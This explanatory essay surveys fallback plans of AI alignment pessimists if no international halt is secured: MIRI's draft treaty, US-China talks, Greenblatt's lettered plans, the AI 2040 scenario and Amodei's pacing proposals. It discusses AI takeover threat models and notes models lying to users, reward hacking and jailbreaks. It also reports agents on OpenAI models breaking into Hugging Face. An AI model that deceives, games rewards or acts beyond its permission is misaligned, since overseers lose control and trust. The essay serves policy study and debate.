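# What Alignment Pessimists Recommend If an International AI Halt Cannot Be Secured

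## What a halt would involve and why pessimists plan for not getting one

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Nobody has built one, but many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say they aim to build something like it. AI alignment research tries to make such systems pursue what their developers, or humanity as a whole, would want. A misaligned AI pursues different goals. Alignment pessimists think researchers will probably not have solved alignment by the time someone builds a superintelligence.

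Alignment pessimists mostly fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than humans hold lasting control over what happens. A takeover could end in human extinction, either because the AIs intended it (to stop people from building rival AIs, for example) or as a by-product of their pursuing other goals. Some pessimists also worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Many people would judge such an outcome worse than extinction.

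Many pessimists therefore want a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI until it can go ahead safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty for one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict both large-scale AI training and dangerous AI research. They call a halt the only acceptable way to mitigate misalignment and takeover.

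### Why pessimists expect alignment to come too late

Engineers build a modern AI model by running an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. The model's behaviour emerges from these weights, and engineers do not write it line by line. Researchers can sometimes link features of the weights to particular inputs or outputs. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.

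Pessimists also point to failures that developers have tried to remove and could not. Users can still jailbreak models by writing prompts that get past the models' restrictions. Models still lie to users and "reward hack", meaning that they exploit an unintended solution instead of doing the task. Pessimists argue that if developers cannot fix these problems, they are unlikely to fix much harder ones in time, especially if the harder ones appear only when a system has become too capable for humans to recover from a mistake.

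This is well short of a proof, and Scher and colleagues do not offer it as one. Experts disagree widely about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They think a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt, because governments impose strict measures in the nuclear industry and elsewhere against risks hundreds of times less likely. So a person can accept their proposal without being a pessimist, though someone who puts the risk at 10% has far more reason to weigh the downsides of a halt than someone who puts it at 90%.

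### What MIRI's draft agreement would do

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with real leverage over AI could join the council later. The coalition would try to bring in nearly every country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues insist on this breadth because they expect a partial halt to collapse. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

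The agreement's main limit would be on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and anyone could train freely below 10²². The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

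A cap on computation alone would not limit AI capabilities for long, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run at the ceiling could match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months, and after five years it could match a run that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no way around it.

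Rivals could check each other's compliance by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. The coalition would find existing chips using intelligence agencies, supply-chain records and data on electricity use, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring. Governments would check on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the people with the relevant skills, who Scher and colleagues estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If a state openly continued its AI development, the coalition would start with export controls,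 diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it could include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the monitoring powers could be used for authoritarian ends. They judge a race to superintelligence worse on each count that matters to them, including authoritarianism, since whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might hold power that nobody could check.

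They believe the scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when the draft was written. Delay weakens it because chips spread, algorithms improve, and once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must control the use of models as well as their training. The draft therefore includes a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, for which some political will might already exist.

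### Where the two governments stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk, but neither has agreed to slow down. In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents like the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models. Donald Trump's administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the talks are named the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House statement and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

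Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agenda for the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

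Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump had long maintained that regulation would help China, but he also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The Shenzhen understanding is a very small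 step compared with MIRI's proposed agreement, which would put inspectors inside both countries' data centres. It covers the military use of AI and does not limit the building of more capable systems.

Xi's public position sounds closer to the pessimists'. He told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China is building its own chip industry to escape US export controls, which the Commerce Department tightened again in the week of the summit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September meeting may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two presidents are due to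 meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The fear of falling behind, and the developers' case

"We must stay ahead," Bessent said after Shenzhen, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes Trump as open to "reasonable" regulation so long as it does not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Part of Bessent's argument is that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, a halt would remove that protection along with the danger, unless it bound Chinese developers just as tightly. Such a halt would be even harder to secure if McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, because a country in that position has little wish to stop.

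Scher and colleagues describe frontier developers as stuck in the same kind of collective action problem with one another, in which each may fear the outcome but a company that stops alone loses its place to a competitor. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes others would build superintelligence without him. This objection is about the feasibility of stopping alone, and a treaty that bound everyone would remove it.

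Pessimists have a harder time answering the argument that a halt is undesirable, because it would hold even if every country signed. AI may bring medical advances that a halt would postpone, possibly for decades. When a member of Congress called for a ban in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, since AI-powered research might save his life. Many developers also think they can learn how to make AI safe while they develop it. OpenAI has described gradually raising the limits on its models' intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Some hope to automate alignment research, so that human-level AI systems would solve the problem before anyone builds a superhuman one.

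Scher and colleagues allow that this last plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. AIs weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and AIs strong enough to solve it may themselves be misaligned. The disagreement is about whether systems in between could be both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, and nobody has yet settled this.

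### The calls for a ban

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and suspend the development of advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bill covers systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Some people who broke the law recklessly could face 20 years in prison.

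Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning an AI-caused incident short of catastrophe that shows people the danger.

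The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Sanders intends to bring the bill back when the new Congress meets in January. But Trump will be president for two more years, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In early December his administration met the leading developers to set deadlines under a voluntary accord on self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that he does not share fears of losing control of AI and maintains that nobody can put a brake on its development.

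Even a law would be only part of a halt. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the bill calls for international agreements against superintelligence, but Congress cannot make China sign one. Without such an agreement, a US ban would be a one-country pause, which Scher and colleagues expect to gain about six months.

It is unclear how much of the public wants a halt. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a late 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. However, the signatories are not a representative sample of the electorate. At the midterms, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and passed about 33 that restrict them. Landes (2026),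 in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cautions that those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The results are therefore poor evidence of support for a halt, though they give politicians a reason to be tough on AI companies, which might indirectly help bring one about.

### Three groups of fallback

Scher and colleagues think that political will would follow if leaders understood the danger. They may be right, but pessimists who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot count on leaders understanding it in time. These pessimists, and others who share some of their worries, have therefore proposed three groups of measures. The first would buy time or prepare for a later stop, by slowing development without a global agreement, building an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous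 development quickly) or getting ready to use a crisis. The second would make the systems that developers are going to build anyway more likely to be safe, through alignment work that may well prove insufficient or through support for the most cautious developer. The third assumes that AI has already escaped human control and aims to make the resulting world less bad for the humans who might survive in it, the AIs that would inherit it, or anyone who could suffer there.

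## How to choose a plan when every plan will probably fail

Alignment pessimists expect most of these fallbacks to fail too, so they have to choose between plans that are unlikely to work, without talking themselves into believing that their favourite will probably succeed.

### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the best-known answer on 1 April 2022, in a post on the forum LessWrong announcing MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He argued that people struggle to stay motivated at such low odds, because doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

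Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival (defined below), so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one "bit" of dignity. Following his advice therefore means doing whatever raises the chance of survival most, without expecting it to be enough. For example, he thought that research into the inner workings of AI models would at best produce a speculative warning, which a developer's managers would find reasons to ignore. He still preferred a world in which somebody had given the warning.

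Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, many readers wondered how much of it Yudkowsky meant. A MIRI colleague posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed. The title was a joke, and so was the last exchange, in which an imagined reader asks whether the whole post is a joke and Yudkowsky answers "of course". The pessimism and the advice were sincere, though "0%" was imprecise. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity or to share Yudkowsky's estimate. In a 2021 survey, five MIRI researchers put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

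Yudkowsky allowed that some part of his understanding might be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier, which he called a miracle. People would then need to be in a position to use it. He had earlier said he wanted a group of trustworthy researchers who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results, because they would probably need that ability in any world where a miracle helped. He also warned that surprises usually make a problem harder, just as an engineer who misunderstands rocketry does not normally build a rocket that flies as planned on half the fuel.

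### Log odds and probability

If an event has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p, and its log odds are the logarithm of that number:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising the chance of survival from 2% to 4% increases the log odds by about 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18. Raising it from 50% to about 67% increases them by the same amount, from zero to 0.71 (about one bit if the logarithm is to base 2). But the second improvement adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 2 for the first.

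Log odds suit a situation in which many small contributions each multiply the odds, because the contributions then simply add up. Starting from 2%, successive doublings of the odds look like this:

| Doublings of the odds | Chance of survival | Points added by the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 10.6 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 14.9 |
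| 6 | 56.6% | 17.1 |

Suppose someone cares about the probability of survival and has no interest in log odds for their own sake. When they compare two projects from the same starting point, the choice of measure makes no difference, because a higher probability always means higher log odds. (They must work out a risky project's overall chance of success first and convert it afterwards. Averaging the log odds of its good and bad outcomes can give a different ranking.)

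The measures imply different amounts of effort. Measured by probability, doubling the odds from 2% adds less than two percentage points, so other aims, perhaps reducing s-risks or living well in the meantime, compete better than they would at 50%. Yudkowsky seems to have followed probability here. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked more like a 50% chance, since effort matters most there, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He used log odds mainly to stay motivated. However, the table also shows that a contribution is worth far more if other people make five more like it, so a pessimist's effort may depend on how many others they expect to join in.

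The choice also affects which possible worlds to prepare for. Someone might give 90% probability to a grim view, on which humanity has a 2% chance of surviving, and 10% to a moderate view, on which it has a 50% chance. A project that adds 0.71 to the log odds of survival on either view would raise the overall chance by about 1.8 percentage points through the grim view and 1.7 through the moderate one. Nearly half of the benefit comes from a view they think is probably wrong, so they have good reason to take seriously a plan that would work only if the moderates are right.

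### Playing to outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to the framing of "dying with dignity" because it made him think of a terminally ill patient who accepts death, which he found demotivating.

Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, but this usually means losing more slowly. A good player works out which cards could still win the game (the player's "outs") and plays as if one of them will come up, even if that is unlikely. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better mindset, because the player stays engaged and hopeful while knowing that they will probably lose.

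But Yudkowsky had already warned against a way of thinking that looks very similar, in which someone has a clever scheme that works only if a certain unlikely thing is true, and assumes it is true because everyone is dead otherwise. His most basic objection was that humanity would not survive this way. If it survives at all, he thought, it will be because people faced their bad odds, kept trying to improve them, and so were ready to use an unexpected piece of luck. He also thought that such an argument could justify one improbable assumption at most, but that in practice people set aside each new unpleasant fact for the same reason and rarely keep count. A plan that rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, works in about one world in 400.

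He also thought that people overrate their own schemes. In a field as unfamiliar and unforgiving as alignment, he would give a plan that seemed certain to work perhaps a 50% chance of working, and a plan that seemed 40% likely to work essentially no chance. Desperate schemes also tend to do harm, because they use up resources and their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway.

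A card player avoids most of these problems because they know what is in the deck, can work out the chance of drawing each card, and lose nothing extra if the card does not come. Nobody has a list of humanity's outs, and a bad plan can make things worse. Ladish acknowledged this danger and said that someone without a real out should spend their time looking for one rather than settle for the closest thing available. He also distinguished between assuming something because it is comforting and working on something that has to succeed if humanity is to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and a person can reasonably work on one of them even if they doubt that the others will.

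The arithmetic seems right to me, and it distinguishes this reasoning from self-deception fairly clearly. The person in the example above who prepares for the moderate view still believes it has only a 10% chance. They would start to deceive themselves if they stopped multiplying by that 10%.

Extreme pessimism about one approach is also a reason to look at others. In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022), a critic asked why anyone who was 99% sure that technical alignment would fail would keep recommending it. The critic's alternatives included persuading researchers to leave capabilities work and reaching an international agreement to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. Commenters replied that MIRI had considered a ban and thought it hopeless, since governments could not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. By 2025 MIRI was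 drafting a treaty, so it had evidently come to share the critic's view that policy was worth the effort.

### Matching the plan to the political will

Pessimists can also ask which plans the people in charge would carry out. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sorts plans by the political will each one needs. More political will means more lead time, the months or years a developer or country can spend on safety instead of speed.

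| Plan | Who has to cooperate | Lead time | How they use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Many governments, closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting useful research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |

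In a handoff, humans pass the work of making later AI systems safe to AI systems that they trust enough to do it. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where almost nobody at the developers makes an effort on safety, and the best remaining option is to build political will. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which makes the odds of takeover about 40 times higher under Plan E.

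The talks between Washington and Beijing fall far short of what Plan A needs, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead for safety, as Plan B would require. Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, which is within the range for Plan C, although the leading American company may have a much smaller lead over its American rivals.

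Greenblatt's percentages are personal estimates, and pessimists dispute them. The main disagreement is over how quickly the chance of success rises with lead time. If a few months of competent work remove much of the risk, Plan C helps a great deal. If alignment needs decades of research, as MIRI's draft treaty allows for, nine months helps little and even ten years may not be enough. Nobody has measured how lead time affects the chance of success, and past engineering projects are a poor guide because their builders could usually learn from a failure and try again.

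### Plans that survive a failed condition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks Yudkowsky's starting odds are too low. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the AI safety field grew no larger or more influential and made no surprising discoveries. He wrote that humanity is not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" (the S-shaped curve that relates log odds to probability), so each improvement raises the probability of success by a worthwhile amount.

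Karnofsky described how this might happen. The first roughly human-level AI systems might not have ambitious goals of their own, or developers might catch problems with measures that people can already identify. They could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and train models on readings of their internal states. Safe systems might then outnumber dangerous ones and help suppress them. He expected this to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, but even badly flawed measures may prevent disaster.

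Karnofsky admitted that the picture was vague and perhaps wishful, and part of it is now out of date. He was reassured that developers in early 2023 trained their models mostly to predict text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward), though he guessed that this would change. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more heavily, but Karnofsky has not become gloomier. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if developers stay reckless, while stressing that they are taking far more risk than they should. By then he worked at the developer Anthropic, so he had a professional stake in the view that a company can help.

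Karnofsky's disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about whether success needs many things to go right. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that people need a plan when they will definitely fail by default and must reach several goals to succeed, as when they start a company. He thinks AI risk is different and that a "playbook" is enough. His playbook contains alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI projects, and he expects each to improve the odds even without the others.

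But the same logic can work against Karnofsky. He put less than a 50% chance on each of the common arguments that his hopeful picture is doomed. If there were four independent arguments, each with a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them were enough to rule out his picture, there would be only a 13% chance that all four were wrong.

Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), applied this reasoning to the safety plan Google published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any frontier developer. He counted eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. For instance, capabilities must grow without sudden jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities, Google must be willing to devote enough computing power to alignment, and AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be a threat. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90%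 chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

Dickens wants developers to prepare a second measure that works if the first one's condition fails, and a third that works if both fail. Three measures with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one works, again if they were independent. But the conditions may well fail together. If alignment is much harder than developers expect, a method for training safe models, a plan to use those models as researchers, and the tests meant to catch mistakes could all fail at once. A pessimist therefore gains most from a backup that does not depend on alignment being tractable, such as the ability to stop development. Dickens notes that the joint probability of a plan's conditions matters more than their number, which is only a rough guide.

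### Why pessimism argues for restraint

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that believing everyone is about to die does not justify breaking moral rules to prevent it. He reasoned that people break these rules in the hope of a great benefit, which a pessimist does not expect to get, and wrote that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". Measured in log odds, a drastic act that doubled a 2% chance of survival would earn a full bit of dignity, but it would add only two percentage points to the probability of survival, and its victims would suffer all of the harm.

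He expected such acts to fail to achieve even their own goals, for reasons their planners tend to overlook. Robbing a bank to feed the poor, for example, also harms everyone who relies on banks. He applied the same reasoning to lying about the danger, whether to keep the public calm or to raise money. If good people lie, nobody will believe them when a real chance of survival appears and they need to cooperate.

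These arguments became urgent in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Duffy (2026) reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the suspect had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member.

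Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence works only if it applies everywhere, and that violence against one person or company cannot achieve that. If an executive left, the company would replace him. If a company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

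He does support force by governments, including a conventional airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails. He distinguishes this force from vigilante violence because, under a law, people know in advance what will happen and how to avoid it. In his view, Altman should have nothing to fear except the laws that apply to everyone else.

Yudkowsky also cited statistics that non-violent movements reach their goals more often, and said that attacks had already harmed his cause. The evidence favors his view but is not conclusive. One commenter who had reviewed the research was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones do not, while another suspected that researchers would hesitate to publish the opposite finding. The backlash matters even to a pessimist who values a few months' delay more than Yudkowsky does, because any longer delay depends on public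 and political support.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, agreed in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that violence is ineffective, and added that it would be immoral even if it worked.

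## Slowing AI development without a global halt

Governments could slow AI development without a global halt. Two governments could make a deal, a single government could regulate its own companies, and states that refuse to cooperate could threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These measures would lengthen the takeoff, the period between the first AI systems that can do an AI developer's programming and systems capable of taking over. The forecasters who have studied this in most detail expect it to last about a year without intervention.

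### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario for such a deal, in July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the six-person team, which included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Greenblatt, who had published his own lettered plans the year before. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, which delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

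In the scenario, a US president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Beijing shares the American worries about disruption and extinction, and that an enforced tie would suit it because it is losing the race. A tie would appeal less to Beijing if it believed it could catch up, as McGuire thinks it may.

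*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a slowdown in which all new training stops for about a year, while people keep using existing models. Training resumes in 2030 at a pace that regulators slow whenever they lack high confidence in safety. Developers publish nearly all their research, though customers' conversations stay private, and companies in many countries may catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, capabilities stop rising while very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres. Regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence around 2040, but the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved.

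Chip buyers and manufacturers declare their purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities, so neither side has to trust the other. The first declarations come from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year the governments account for every company holding more than about 2,800, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would allow only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Inspectors are expected to lose track of about 1% of chips at first. Analysts find half of those in data centres they identify from satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. In Alexander's version, the other side can audit the facilities that hold 98.5% of existing chips.

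The proposal also includes a way to undo the progress if the deal fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of each other's militaries. If the deal collapsed, the US would move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Governments would also steer progress towards larger data centres and away from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

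### The less cooperative variants

The authors have put the chance that Plan A, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20%. For Plan A as they define it in their comparison of plans, the range is 3 to 15%, according to Hamamoto. Eli Lifland, one of the six, estimated how long the takeoff would last under each alternative and how likely humanity would be to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI:

| Plan | What the US does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
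| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
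| D | Lets companies race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The authors disagree most about Plan C, where Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70% and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. All five authors who gave odds think the race is the most likely course.

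They have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. In their scenario, the US merges its leading AI laboratories into one project under the president and refuses foreign inspection. The rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AIs and moving towards war. Politicians could also adopt the plan's sabotage without its slowdown, which would add the risk of war to the dangers of the race.

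### Restricting the supply of computing power

Some supporters of a deal would rather limit the supply of chips. Plan A lets the number of chips grow enormously and relies on regulators to hold back improvements in algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers what he calls "Plan A*", in which algorithms may improve but governments restrict computing power enough to keep progress slow. He thinks this would buy 15 to 30 years on its own in many possible worlds. One of the scenario's authors replied that it is among about five plans that could compete with theirs.

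Another participant would go further and destroy chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal then failed, the race could not restart at full speed for 10 to 20 years, because companies would first have to rebuild the factories. He trusts governments far more to control physical objects such as chips and factories than to judge algorithms.

He gave an example of how regulators might fail. An Indian company with a lenient national regulator publishes a technique that makes its model subtly smarter. American officials are busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time interpretability tests show signs of a problem, everyone has copied the technique, and a president would have to threaten war to reverse it. He doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold.

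The authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little if computing power were abundant, could gain a decisive lead in a world that had given up most of it. The critic answered that chips tend to break after about five years, so a secret project with no new supply would have trouble lasting that long.

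### What the United States could require by itself

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came out in favour of slowing down in September. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked machines across the internet. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek global coordination. The second step needs government support because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.

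His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and control over the pace of the frontier. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.

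An invented example shows why such a short wait could matter. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Five models would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 months, or just under a year. Waiting two and a half months after each of the first four would add ten months, for a total of nearly 22. It would also stop the interval between models from shrinking towards zero. But the company would lose less time if older models could keep working on the next model during each wait.

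Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful developers can make the risks very small.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed humans. Such a limit could hold for decades if regulators insisted on strong evidence of safety before raising it, or for a few weeks if they accepted each developer's own judgement.

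The AI Futures Project's August proposals for domestic law, which Hamamoto summarises, include a temporary pause and a rule that developers may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's wait is two to three months. Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety work. A law imposing both shares would leave 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading developers spend about half of their computing power on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

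### Deterrence by sabotage

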